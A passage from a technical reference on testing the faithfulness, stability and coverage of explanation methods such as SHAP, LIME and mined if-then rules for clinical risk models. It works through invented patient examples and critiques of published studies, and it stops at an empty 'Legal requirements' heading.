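SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output for a patient and the background average. A linear surrogate built from them therefore returns exactly 38% for the woman, which guarantees a concordance of 1.

In the two-input example, SHAP gave 16 points to the coma score and 10 to the platelet count. The test checks only that the points add up to 26, so it would also have passed a split of 1 and 25, or an explanation that gave all 26 points to the patient's bed number, which isn't one of the inputs. A faithful attribution must also divide the total correctly.

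SHAP has a better claim to faithfulness than the bed number, because its division comes from running the model on partial records. Whether that division is right depends on how fairly filling the gaps with background data represents what the model does without an input, and adding up the values doesn't test this.

The exact match also disappears once the software shortens the list. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* gives an example in which a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, uses ten personal characteristics to predict whether someone is a frequent caffeine user. The model's output for one person was 0.72. SHAP's top four inputs added up to 0.67, for a concordance of about 0.95. LIME's four-input explanations of the same output had an average concordance of 0.78, so they missed by about 0.22 on average. Hardly any doctor would read several dozen attributions,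 so the shortened list is the one to test.

SHAP did much worse than LIME over the neighbourhood. LEAF measured how well each surrogate matched the model's classifications of altered copies, using the F1 score (which penalises both missed positives and false ones). LIME scored 0.76 and SHAP scored 0.38. LEAF notes that this comparison favours LIME, because LIME fits its weights to minimise error on such copies.

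A score called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests the division directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\!\left[\Bigl(\phi^{\top}I-\bigl[f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\right]$$

*I* is a set of changes that the tester subtracts from the patient's values, and *φ* holds the attributions, treated here as rates of change. The first term is the fall in risk that the explanation predicts, and the square bracket is the fall that the model produces. If the explanation attributes half a percentage point of risk to each mg/dL of urea, lowering urea by 20 should lower the risk by 10 points. If the risk falls by only 4, the squared error is 36. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors over many changes, so lower is better, and the bed-number explanation would score very badly. The measure's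 weakness is that the score depends on which changes the tester chooses. Small changes test whether the explanation describes the model close to the patient, while large ones test whether it describes the difference between her and somebody else, and an attribution can be right about only one of these.

### Removing the important inputs

Deletion tests work for any explanation that ranks inputs, with or without a surrogate. The tester replaces the values of the top *K* inputs and records how far the model's output falls. This drop is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. The tester then restores the full record and replaces every input except those *K*. The drop in output from the full record is now the explanation's sufficiency, and a smaller drop is better, despite the name.

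$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }K}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{only top }K})$$

A second invented patient is a 66-year-old man whose predicted risk of death is 0.80. Explanation A ranks his coma score of 4 and his high urea highest, while Explanation B ranks his age and platelet count highest. The tester replaces each removed value with the unit's median.

Removing A's two inputs lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.35, and keeping only them gives 0.70. A's comprehensiveness is therefore 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45 and its sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. For B, the corresponding risks are 0.75 and 0.30, so its comprehensiveness is 0.05 and its sufficiency is 0.50. A scores much better on both measures because removing the man's coma score and urea eliminates most of his predicted risk, while keeping only those two values nearly reproduces it.

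The result depends on the unit medians, though. The tester could have used the medians for ventilated patients, who tend to have low coma scores and high urea themselves. She could also have used zeros. The man's scores might then look like this:

| Replacement for removed values | A: comprehensiveness | A: sufficiency | B: comprehensiveness | B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit medians | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
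| Medians of ventilated patients | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Zeros | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 | −0.08 |

With ventilated patients as the reference, A still does better than B, but by much less, because the replacement values are similar to the real ones. With zeros, B scores better on comprehensiveness. The coma scale starts at 3, so no patient has a score of 0, and a decision tree that separates scores below 5 from the rest sends a 0 down the same branch as the man's real 4. In such a tree, setting the score to zero doesn't remove its effect. Setting his age to zero makes him a newborn. The negative sufficiency scores mean that the model gave a record of mostly zeros a higher risk than his real record.

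A deletion score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports what replaced the removed values. Averaging over replacements from many real reference patients is safer than relying on one artificial record. Deleting random pairs of inputs many times provides a useful comparison, because a drop of 0.45 from deleting the two listed inputs means little if random pairs produce drops of 0.40. Scores are also hard to compare between explanations of different lengths, because longer lists usually score better. A list of every input always has a sufficiency of zero, since nothing is removed.

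The main reason to compute both scores is that some models can reach the same prediction from different features. For example, a model might raise the predicted risk if either urea or creatinine is high. When a patient has high levels of both, removing urea changes nothing because creatinine still raises the risk, so an explanation that lists only urea has a comprehensiveness of zero. Its sufficiency is excellent, however, because urea alone is enough to raise the risk. Someone who measured only comprehensiveness would reject an explanation that is correct but incomplete.

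Deletion scores can also fail to distinguish between explanations. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that predict malnutrition levels from 253 regional records in Madagascar. For their XGBoost model, the deletion score was about 0.62 with both LIME and SHAP, whether they replaced the top three inputs or 82 of the 83. They attribute this to the model's extreme confidence, which they argue makes the output shift by about the same amount whichever inputs are replaced. But the constant score could also mean that the top three inputs included everything the model was using, in which case both explanations were good. The score can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and the audit used only 30 test records, too few to support much of a conclusion.

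The same audit shows how easily a tester can read a score backwards. Its formula is

$$F_K(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top }K})|}{|f(x)|}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is 1 when deletion changes nothing, yet Ralinirina and colleagues describe values near 1 as a sign that the deleted inputs mattered. For their neural network, LIME's top three inputs scored 0.984 and SHAP's 0.839, and they take LIME's high score as evidence that it had found inputs of real importance. By the formula, replacing LIME's three inputs moved the output by less than 2% on average, and replacing SHAP's moved it by 16%. SHAP's list was the better one.

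### Testing on patients who don't exist

A deletion test has to run the model on a made-up record. If the tester sets the man's urea to the unit median but leaves his creatinine at five times the normal level, one blood test indicates healthy kidneys and the other indicates failing ones. Almost no real patient has this combination, so the model had few or no such records to learn from, and its output for them is close to arbitrary.

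This makes the man's 0.35 ambiguous. Part of the fall from 0.80 may come from losing his coma score and urea, and part from the oddness of the record that remains. An explanation could score highly only because replacing the inputs it names produces the strangest records. Ralinirina and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues, who found the same flaw in a related measure that shuffles an input's values between records, forcing the model to extrapolate. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* acknowledges that local fidelity also has this problem, because the altered copies may not resemble anything in the data. LIME and SHAP also run the model on made-up records when they compute an explanation, so a method and its test can share an error and appear to confirm each other.

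There are ways around this, but each changes what the test measures. The tester could fill the gap with a value that fits the rest of the record. But estimating the man's urea from his creatinine would give another high value and remove almost no information, so an explanation that rightly listed urea would score close to zero. She could avoid strange records by retraining the model without urea, but that produces a different model, which might rely on creatinine instead. Its accuracy would show whether predicting death requires urea, not whether the original model used it for this man. Developers could also blank out random inputs during training so that the model learns to handle partial records. That seems the cleanest solution, but a hospital that has bought a finished model can't do it.

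Until someone solves this problem, a large difference between two explanations, such as 0.45 against 0.05, is probably meaningful if it persists across several sensible replacements, but a difference of a few hundredths probably isn't.

### Models whose reasons are known

A tester who builds the model herself knows its reasons. She can take a scorecard like the one from Zhu and colleagues, give the explanation software access only to its inputs and outputs, and see whether the software recovers the points. A simple score is the share of the true top *K* inputs that appear in the explanation's top *K*:

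$$\text{recovery}=\frac{|E_K\cap T_K|}{K}$$

where *E*ₖ is the explanation's list and *T*ₖ the true one. If three of the four inputs match, recovery is 0.75.

This avoids most problems with strange records, because the tester can read the answer from the card. But the "true" list depends on the chosen reference, just as SHAP values depend on their background. The woman got 9 points for being on a ventilator. If nine in ten patients on the unit are ventilated, the average patient gets 8.1 points for it, and SHAP would attribute only 0.9 points to her ventilator. Both numbers are correct, but a tester who expects 9 will mark SHAP down for giving 0.9.

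Another version of the test is to plant a fault in the model and check whether the explanation reveals it. Jabbour and colleagues' age-biased pneumonia model comes close to this. The true reason for a prediction may be something that a given type of explanation cannot express. For example, a heat map can colour parts of an X-ray, but it cannot show "aged 80 or over".

The bigger limitation is that success on a simple model may not carry over to a complicated one, because models whose reasons are easy to know also tend to have outputs that are easy to explain. In LEAF's results on the caffeine data, surrogates had high local fidelity for linear and logistic models and, with LIME, for random forests. Fidelity was very poor with either method for a neural network and a support vector machine (a model that can draw a curved boundary between classes).

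A hospital's records can seem to provide known reasons to check explanations against. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether an adult on an Australian ward will set off a "red flag" alarm in the next eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation, set off each alarm. For correctly predicted alarms, the researchers checked whether the top input in the explanation was the measurement that later set off the alarm, or a value derived from it.

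With SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model, the two matched in 48% of cases. For a neural network, they matched in 69% with SHAP and in 73% with deep Taylor decomposition, a method that traces the output back through the network neuron by neuron. But in 37% of the XGBoost cases, SHAP's top input was administrative, such as length of stay, which never sets off an alarm. Excluding cases where the top input was administrative, the match rate was between 75% and 80% for all three combinations of model and explanation method.

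These figures are useful to a clinician who wants an early hint about what will go wrong. They don't measure faithfulness, because the trigger is a fact about the patient, not the model. If XGBoost did rely on length of stay in those 37% of cases, SHAP's explanations of them were faithful, even though the benchmark counted them all as failures.

### Scrambling the model

A randomisation test looks for explanations that have nothing to do with the model. The tester explains a patient's prediction, then scrambles the model and explains the same patient again. In a neural network she can replace the learned weights with random ones. For a model made of trees, she can shuffle the outcomes in the training data, so that survivors and deaths fall on patients at random, and train it again. The score is how much the explanation changed:

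$$\text{change}=1-\text{sim}\bigl(E_f(x),\,E_{\tilde f}(x)\bigr)$$

Here *f̃* is the scrambled model and sim measures similarity, for example as the correlation between the two rankings of inputs. A heat map that outlines the same patch of lung after the model is scrambled can't have depended on what the model had learned. The reassuring explanations of untrained models that Hatherley and colleagues mention would fail this test.

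Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. A method that assigned attributions at random would pass because its answers would differ each time. The test can therefore expose an explanation method that ignores the model, but it can't show that a method describes the model correctly. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) left such tests out of their benchmark because they consider them more useful for deep learning than for tabular data.

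Like the scorecard test, the randomisation test mostly evaluates the explanation method. A good result makes it more reasonable to trust the woman's explanation, but only the surrogate and deletion tests score that explanation itself.

### Stability

Stability and faithfulness are separate properties, and a method can have either one without the other. For example, a method that listed age, coma score and ventilator use for every patient would be perfectly stable, because the list would stay the same if the software ran again or a nurse corrected a blood result. It would also be useless, because the list would contain no information about any particular patient.

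There are two ways to measure stability. One is to explain the same record repeatedly, because LIME (and SHAP, when there are many inputs) relies on random sampling. LEAF does this 50 times and averages the overlap between the lists of inputs:

$$\text{reiteration similarity}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{|\Phi\cap\Phi'|}{|\Phi\cup\Phi'|}\right]$$

where Φ and Φ′ are the lists from two runs. If one run gives coma score, urea, platelets and age, and the next gives coma score, urea, temperature and ventilator, they share two inputs out of six and the overlap is 0.33. The other way is to alter the record slightly and measure how much the attributions move. Pereira and colleagues do this with 20 small perturbations and report both the average change and the largest.

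Any variation between runs on the same record and model is noise from the explanation method. When the record changes slightly, the variation may come from the model itself. If a tree in the woman's model splits at a urea of 40 mg/dL, correcting her value from 41 to 39 can change both her risk and the reasons for it. A faithful explanation then has to change too, and one that stayed the same would be wrong despite scoring better on stability.

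Averaging stability and faithfulness into one number is a bad idea. Ralinirina and colleagues do this in their "Trust Score", which weights the two equally. An explanation that always listed the same irrelevant inputs would get a perfect Trust Score of 1. It would get full marks for stability because it never changes, and full marks for fidelity under their formula because deleting irrelevant inputs leaves the output unchanged.

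### Do the methods and the tests agree?

Different explanation methods give different answers, and different tests rank the methods in different orders, so the choice of method and test matters.

LEAF's experiments covered six kinds of model and four data sets, three of them medical, with between 10 and 279 inputs. On the caffeine data, SHAP was perfectly stable and did better than LIME on concordance, while LIME did better on local fidelity for some models. SHAP's advantage came largely from having only ten inputs, far fewer than in a modern hospital record, which allowed the software to evaluate every subset. On the data sets with more inputs, it had to sample subsets, and its explanations varied from run to run. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* concludes that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

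LEAF also tests whether following an explanation changes the model's output as expected. It changes the patient's values as the explanation suggests, by just enough that the output should reach the decision boundary, and runs the model again. For a fictional 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81, lowering her systolic pressure from 235 to 125.5 and changing two other inputs brought the output to 0.49, just under the boundary of 0.5. This example was selected because it worked well. An explanation can do well on this test and poorly on local fidelity. In the caffeine case, SHAP did better than LIME on the test, although its local fidelity was half of LIME's.

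Clinical data show similar disagreement between methods. In the study by Brankovic and colleagues, agreement on the top input was 84% for adult ward patients and 55% in a second data set on children's readmission to hospital. Agreement on the top two inputs, in either order, was 20% and below 1%, respectively. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, an earlier study by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues at the same hospitals, compared overall rankings and found mostly poor to moderate agreement. A doctor who reads only the first line of an explanation might rarely notice a conflict on the adult wards, but one who reads three lines would nearly always find one.

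Brankovic and colleagues think that at least some of the explanations must be wrong, but that doesn't quite follow. They compared explanations of XGBoost with explanations of a neural network, and two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Vital signs also depend on one another, as the researchers note, so two lists with different entries may describe the same clinical pattern.

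LIME and SHAP define importance differently, so they can disagree about the same model. An input matters in LIME if small changes to it move the output, and in SHAP if the output would be different at background values. For the man with a coma score of 4, a change to 5 might make no difference, while a change to the unit median would halve his predicted risk. LIME would then give the coma score almost no weight and SHAP would rank it first, and both would describe the model accurately. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check what each method measures, but it doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since two methods can share a flaw.

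The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues is broader than these studies, covering 32 data sets and three kinds of model (logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost). It compares LIME, Kernel SHAP (the version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation. Feature Ablation replaces one input at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that input's attribution. One faithfulness score is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the attributions and the changes in output when the tester perturbs the inputs. For the other, selectivity, the tester removes inputs in order of importance and tracks how quickly the output falls; lower values are better.

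Pereira and colleagues grouped the models by accuracy and averaged the scores within each group. For cases that all three models predicted correctly, the average correlations were between 0.81 and 0.94 for Feature Ablation, between 0.28 and 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and between −0.08 and 0.28 for LIME. They suspect that Feature Ablation does so well because its calculation is nearly the same as the test's. Selectivity scores hardly differed between the methods. In one typical group they were 0.488 for Feature Ablation, 0.500 for Kernel SHAP and 0.495 for LIME, which gives almost no reason to prefer one method over another.

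When all three models were wrong about a case, LIME's correlations were even lower in eight of the ten groups, while Kernel SHAP's changed little. This is a concern for LIME because doctors most need a faithful explanation when the prediction is wrong. But the sample included at most five cases per outcome in each data set, and a wrongly predicted case isn't necessarily unusual.

LIME usually had the lowest faithfulness but was also usually the most stable. Its average sensitivity to small changes was between 0.12 and 0.45, compared with 0.99 to 1.40 for Kernel SHAP. The settings may explain part of this difference. Pereira and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation, while the standard software uses more than 2,000. Their data sets had 93 inputs on average, so much of Kernel SHAP's instability could be sampling noise. They also gave LIME a very narrow neighbourhood, with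 a width of 0.1, and suggest that a narrow neighbourhood may capture too little of the model's behaviour. At that width, most of the altered copies probably had almost no influence on the surrogate. A surrogate fitted to so little information could return much the same small weights every time, which would help explain LIME's stability.

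## What share of recommendations receives a usable explanation?

The tests of faithfulness and stability score one explanation at a time. A hospital that is choosing a system also needs to know how often its doctors will get an explanation that passes. Two fractions describe this:

$$\text{nominal coverage}=\frac{\text{eligible outputs with any explanation}}{\text{all eligible outputs}}$$

$$\text{usable coverage}=\frac{\text{eligible outputs whose explanation passes every stated test}}{\text{all eligible outputs}}$$

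"Usable coverage" is this reference's own term, not a standard measure. It depends on tests of faithfulness, stability and readability, so anyone who reports it has to state which tests they used and what counted as a pass. For the intensive care model, a hospital might set four requirements. The listed inputs must reproduce the predicted risk to within 5 percentage points. Deleting them must lower the predicted risk by more than deleting the same number of random inputs. The lists from two runs of the software must share at least 60% of their inputs, and each list must have at most five.

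Suppose the model raises 200 alerts in a month, the software explains 190 of them, and 150 of those explanations pass. Nominal coverage is 95% and usable coverage is 75%. Dividing 150 by 190 would give 79%, but that figure could rise if the software returned no explanations for difficult patients. With all 200 alerts in the denominator, withholding an explanation that would fail lowers nominal coverage but doesn't change usable coverage.

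Separate pass rates for the four tests aren't enough to work out usable coverage. If each test passes 90% of explanations, the share that passes all four could be from 60% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

SHAP and LIME return an explanation, however poor, whenever the model can run, so their nominal coverage is close to 100% and uninformative. Nominal coverage is worth reporting only for methods that can fail to find an explanation, such as rules and counterfactual searches.

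Unlike nominal coverage, an anchor rule's coverage is the share of records that meet the rule's conditions. Software could find a different rule for each of 1,000 patients, giving nominal coverage of 100%, even if each rule covered only 1% of records.

The success rate of a counterfactual search is the share of patients for whom the search finds an altered record that reaches the target, so it is closer to nominal coverage. It depends heavily on which variables the search can change. If the search can change any of them, it will nearly always succeed, but it may do so by changing a 71-year-old woman's age to 30. It will fail more often if it can change only blood tests and vital signs and must keep them realistic, especially for patients whose risk is far above the threshold.

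### Rules mined from patients' outcomes

Medical informatics researcher Gang Luo has measured nominal coverage in several studies of a rule-based method. *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results* (Luo, 2016) describes the method, which uses one model to make predictions and a separate collection of if-then rules only to explain them. The predictive model can therefore be as complicated as its developers like.

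Luo tried this on the records of 9,948 patients from all 50 US states, 1,904 of whom were diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within the following year. The predictive model had won a public competition and combined eight sets of boosted trees with four random forests.

To build the rules, the software first turns measurements into ranges, such as a body mass index of 35 or more. It then searches the training records for combinations of up to four conditions that often come before a diagnosis. Each rule has to reach a minimum support and a minimum confidence. If *A* stands for the rule's conditions and *Y* for the outcome,

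$$\text{support}=P(A\text{ and }Y),\qquad \text{confidence}=P(Y\mid A)$$

Luo required each rule to have a support of at least 1% and a confidence of at least 50%. One resulting rule applies to patients who, in the past three years, were prescribed an ACE inhibitor (a drug mainly for high blood pressure and heart failure) and reached a body mass index of 35.

The search produced 178,814 rules. Luo discarded those that added little to a more general rule, which left 2,601. A diabetes specialist then marked the values that could plausibly go with diabetes, and removing every rule that contained any other value left 415. When the model predicts diabetes, the software looks up the rules the patient meets and shows a few of them. A patient who meets none gets no explanation. Luo tested the system on a fifth of the patients, whose records were not used to build it. Among the patients the model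 correctly predicted would develop diabetes, 87.4% met at least one rule.

The method needed a change before it could handle rarer outcomes. In Luo (2020), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, an XGBoost model predicts whether someone with asthma will go to an emergency department or be admitted to hospital because of it in the next year. The data came from Intermountain Healthcare, a large health system in Utah and Idaho, and only 3.6% of the training records preceded such a visit. A rule with a support of 1% would have had to fit more than a quarter of those records, and few useful rules are that general. Luo therefore replaced support with commonality, the share of records with the outcome that meet the rule's conditions:

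$$\text{commonality}=P(A\mid Y)$$

The minimum commonality was 0.2%, and a rule could have up to five conditions. At least one rule applied to 391 (89.7%) of the 436 patients whom the model correctly predicted to have a hospital visit.

Two further studies applied the method to asthma at other sites. *Testing the Generalizability of an Automated Method for Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, by Tong, Messinger and Luo, reports that the method explained 134 of 153 correct predictions (87.6%) for adults at University of Washington Medicine, an academic health system. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results*, by Luo, Nau and colleagues, reports that it explained 2,204 of 2,259 (97.57%) at Kaiser Permanente Southern California.

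| | Diabetes | Asthma, Intermountain | Asthma, Washington | Asthma, Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct positive predictions with a rule | 87.4% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 44.8% | 22.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Minimum confidence of a rule | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average number of rules per correctly predicted patient | 42 | 974 | 5,297 | 1,516 |

Luo and colleagues lowered the minimum commonality to 0.08% and the minimum confidence to 25% at Kaiser because hospital visits were harder to predict from its data. Lower minimums let in more rules, which can only raise coverage, so the higher figure at Kaiser doesn't show that the method worked better there. Luo recommends choosing the thresholds partly so that the rules explain a large share of the correct predictions, which makes high coverage to some extent a result of the settings. The lower confidence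 minimum also let in weaker rules at Kaiser, where a rule could qualify even if three-quarters of the training records that met its conditions did not precede a hospital visit.

### The predictions left out

All four studies conclude that their coverage is high enough for routine clinical use. This is hard to judge because they measured coverage only on correct positive predictions. A doctor seeing a prediction doesn't yet know whether it is correct, so she needs to know how often positive predictions, correct or not, come with an explanation.

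The diabetes model's positive predictive value, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, was 44.8%. Out of 100 positive predictions, about 45 were correct, and about 39 of those came with a rule. Luo does not report how many of the 55 false alarms had one. Coverage of all positive predictions could therefore be between 39% (if no false alarm had a rule) and 94% (if they all did). The same calculation for asthma at Intermountain gives a range of 20% to 98%.

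A figure at the low end wouldn't necessarily be worse, because doctors could then treat a missing explanation as a sign that the prediction might be wrong. The researchers could have found the true figure by checking the rules against the false alarms in the same test data.

The method also leaves every low-risk prediction unexplained by design, because Luo treats these as normal cases that need no explanation. The asthma model flagged the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, so nominal coverage could not exceed 10% if every prediction counted as eligible. The other 90% included 376 of the 812 patients in the test year who went on to have a hospital visit. Intermountain wanted the predictions to help care managers decide whom to enrol in a support programme with limited places, but a manager who wondered why one of those 376 patients had a low predicted risk would have had no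 explanation.

### What the rules explain

Coverage in these studies is not evidence of faithfulness, because the rules come from what happened to past patients rather than from the model's calculations. The software could have shown the same rules if a different model, or a coin toss, had flagged the same patient. The asthma model influenced the rules only through the choice of inputs. Luo built the Intermountain rules from the 50 inputs that XGBoost ranked as most important, out of the 142 it used.

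Luo describes a "paradox" that follows from this. Two patients meet the same rule, but the model correctly predicts a hospital visit for one and no visit for the other. The software shows the rule to the first patient's doctor and shows nothing to the second's. Luo attributes the difference to other characteristics of the second patient that offset the risk. That may well be right, but then the rule leaves out whatever made the model treat the two patients differently, and a large part of a local explanation's purpose is to show this.

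The clinical filter makes it even harder to detect a fault in the model from the rules. A clinician approves in advance only those values that could plausibly go with a bad outcome. If the asthma model relied on a quirk of record-keeping, such as which clerk had entered the data, the clinician would not have approved that value and no rule could include it. The doctor would instead see a sensible rule about emergency visits.

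The filtering of the rules affects how much weight to give to doctors' approval of them. The diabetes specialist found all 415 rules clinically meaningful, and two outside doctors accepted 97.8% and 98.3% of them. Luo attributes the specialist's verdict mainly to the filtering, which had already removed anything the specialist considered implausible.

The rules may still be useful. Each one summarizes what happened to earlier patients, and a care manager planning help for someone may want that more than an account of how the model reached its prediction. It would be more accurate to introduce the rules with "patients with these characteristics often end up in hospital" than to present them as the reasons for the prediction.

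Usable explanations would also need to be readable. At Intermountain, asthma patients whose outcomes were predicted correctly met an average of 974 rules each, and one patient met 9,223. Many of these rules differed by a single condition. Among patients with an explanation, each patient's rules together contained an average of 21.5 different conditions that Luo classed as actionable, meaning that a clinician had linked them to at least one intervention.

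Luo proposes ranking the rules and displaying only a few that overlap as little as possible. That would solve the problem of length, but the doctor would then see perhaps three rules out of 974, and coverage does not measure whether those three matter most for her patient. She also may not be able to act on a rule described as "actionable". For patients in poor neighbourhoods, for example, one of the listed interventions is to provide living-wage programmes in the area.

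### When the reason is rare

A minimum commonality excludes rare reasons. In the Intermountain training data, a rule had to fit at least 0.2% of the 11,332 records that preceded a hospital visit, which is 23 records. A cause that appeared in only 22 of them could not have its own rule, however reliably it led to a hospital visit. Each record covers one patient in one year, so a patient with repeated visits could supply several of the 23.

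For example, cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus, appeared in 458 training records. Only 11 of those preceded an asthma hospital visit, so no rule that included cystic fibrosis could reach the commonality threshold. Bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a chronic lung disease that mostly affects babies born very early, appeared in 429 records, and 35 of those preceded a visit. That met the threshold, but a rule with this condition alone would have had a confidence of only 8%. Adding conditions might have raised the confidence to 50%, but at least 23 of the 35 records would have had to meet all of them.

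A patient with a rare disease can still match a rule about a common one. Suppose a man with cystic fibrosis visited the emergency department 15 times last year and had prescriptions for 25 asthma medications. He meets one of Luo's published rules, which requires at least 12 emergency visits and at least 21 different medications. He therefore counts as explained, although the explanation omits his cystic fibrosis. Nominal coverage treats him the same as a patient whose asthma is simply badly controlled.

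Lower thresholds would admit rarer reasons but also more coincidences. At Washington, the minimum commonality was 1% of 1,184 records, so a rule needed only 12 cases. If 24 training records met a rule's conditions and 12 of them preceded a hospital visit, its confidence would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 69%. Even this interval is too optimistic, because the software keeps only the combinations that look best in the training data from a very large number of candidates, so some will have qualified by luck. Luo gives overfitting as one reason not to set the minimum too low.

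The rules did fit fewer patients when the researchers counted everyone who later had the outcome, including those whom the model had missed. For diabetes, coverage fell from 87.4% to 80.3%. The model found 84.4% of future cases (its sensitivity), which makes it possible to work out the coverage *m* among the 15.6% that it missed:

$$0.803=0.844\times0.874+0.156\,m\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx0.42$$

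The rules fitted about 42% of the missed cases, less than half the rate among the cases the model found. Subtracting the counts reported in the asthma studies gives the equivalent shares. The rules fitted 171 of the 376 missed cases (45%) at Intermountain, 739 of 2,094 (35%) at Kaiser, and 13 of 65 (20%) at Washington.

Luo suggests that patients whose outcomes are hard to predict are also hard to explain with rules, since each rule is itself a small predictive model. This fits the idea that rare reasons cause the gaps in coverage, but it is weak evidence, because the patients without explanations weren't necessarily unusual. Many of them presumably had few visits and few prescriptions that year, so a rule that requires 12 emergency visits couldn't fit them. A proper test would measure how unusual each patient's record was and compare coverage between ordinary and unusual records, but none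 of the four studies does this.

### Adults and children

The closest they come is a comparison by age. At Intermountain, the rules explained 182 of 197 correct predictions for adults (92.4%) and 209 of 239 for children (87.4%). Luo attributes the difference to children's hospital visits being harder to predict. But the numbers are small enough for the difference to be chance. It is 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

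$$0.049\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.924\times0.076}{197}+\frac{0.874\times0.126}{239}}=0.049\pm0.056$$

or −0.7 to 10.5 points. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference at all. They are also compatible with a gap of ten points, which would matter to a children's clinic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.9 points, a study would need about 580 correct predictions in each age group.

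The much larger Kaiser study found no such gap. Luo and colleagues explained 1,605 of 1,647 correct predictions for adults (97.5%) and 599 of 612 for children (97.9%). Coverage was 0.4 percentage points higher for children, with an interval from 0.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher. This makes a general disadvantage for children less likely, although the lower thresholds had brought coverage so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap.

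Children made up more than half of the correct predictions in the Intermountain comparison, but a small group may have almost no correct predictions to count in a single test year. The Intermountain test data had 95 records of people with cystic fibrosis, and only one of them preceded an asthma hospital visit. If the model predicted that visit, coverage for the group was either 0% or 100%. If it didn't, coverage was undefined because there was no correct prediction to explain.

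### Rules mined from the model

Coverage is more informative when the rules come from the model itself. In *Explaining Random Forest Predictions with Association Rules*, Boström, Gurung and colleagues (2018) collected the paths through the decision trees in random forests of 100 trees. Each path, from the first question to the final answer, is an if-then rule. They then searched the paths for combinations of conditions that usually went with the same answer.

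They then measured two rates on new records. The unexplained rate is the share of records that no rule fits. The disagreement rate is the share that fit at least one rule whose prediction differs from the forest's. In Luo's method, the rules shown cannot disagree with the model, because they all predict the bad outcome and the software shows them only when the model predicts that outcome.

Boström and colleagues compared four methods of collecting the paths, using eight standard data sets with between 150 and 1,728 records. Only a few were medical, and others were about wine, glass and tic-tac-toe. Averaged over all data sets and settings, the unexplained rate ranged from 22% to 34% and the disagreement rate from 5% to 18%. The method with the lowest unexplained rate had the highest disagreement rate, as one would expect if looser rules fit more records but also fit more of them wrongly.

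Subtracting both rates from 100% leaves the share of records for which at least one rule fits and every fitting rule agrees with the forest. This share was 62%, 60%, 59% and 61% for the four approaches. Nominal coverage, the share of records that any rule fitted, varied much more, from 66% to 78%. One approach was clearly ahead on nominal coverage, but almost all of its advantage came from records where the rules contradicted the forest or one another.

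These averages include poor settings. On six of the eight data sets, some settings left fewer than 20% of records unexplained while keeping disagreement to about 10% or less. The data sets were far smaller and simpler than hospital records, so the percentages themselves are unlikely to carry over to a clinical model.

A rule can agree with the forest's prediction yet include conditions that hardly affected it, so agreement is only a minimal test of faithfulness. In the diabetes data, one rule for a positive prediction combined a high glucose test result with a diastolic blood pressure between 61 and 73.2. As Boström and colleagues note, that blood pressure is normal, so the prediction probably depended mainly on the glucose result.

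A rule that contradicts the forest can still be right about the world. This happened with some rules in tic-tac-toe, where anyone can check who has won. Such a rule describes the game correctly, but it can't explain why the forest gave the wrong answer.

### What an average can hide

A hospital could measure usable coverage carefully and still overlook a serious problem by reporting only the average. Suppose it explains predictions for 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are typical and 100 are atypical. The explanations pass all the tests for 95% of the typical patients and 60% of the atypical ones (both rates are invented). Usable coverage is

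$$\frac{900\times0.95+100\times0.60}{1000}=\frac{855+60}{1000}=91.5\%$$

which sounds reassuring. But 85 patients have no usable explanation, and 40 of them are atypical. A tenth of the patients account for nearly half of the failures, and an atypical patient is eight times as likely as a typical one to go without.

The average also gives developers little reason to fix this. Raising the pass rate for typical patients from 95% to 98% would produce 27 more usable explanations and bring the average to 94.2%, as would raising the rate for atypical patients from 60% to 87%. The first improvement would probably be easier, because there are far more typical patients to learn from, but it would leave 40 of the 100 atypical patients without a usable explanation.

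Reporting the two groups separately solves this, but the figures are less certain. If the hospital tested a random sample of 200 explanations, about 20 would belong to atypical patients. If 12 of those passed, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%, so the true rate could be poor or fairly good. Testing the explanations of all 100 atypical patients would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69% if the same share passed. A hospital that can't test every explanation should therefore test a larger share of those for atypical patients, then weight the results so that the overall figure reflects the real mix of patients.

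Researchers should also decide which patients count as atypical before anyone looks at the explanations. Otherwise, they may label patients as atypical because the explanations for them failed, which would guarantee a gap between typical and atypical patients.

### Legal requirements

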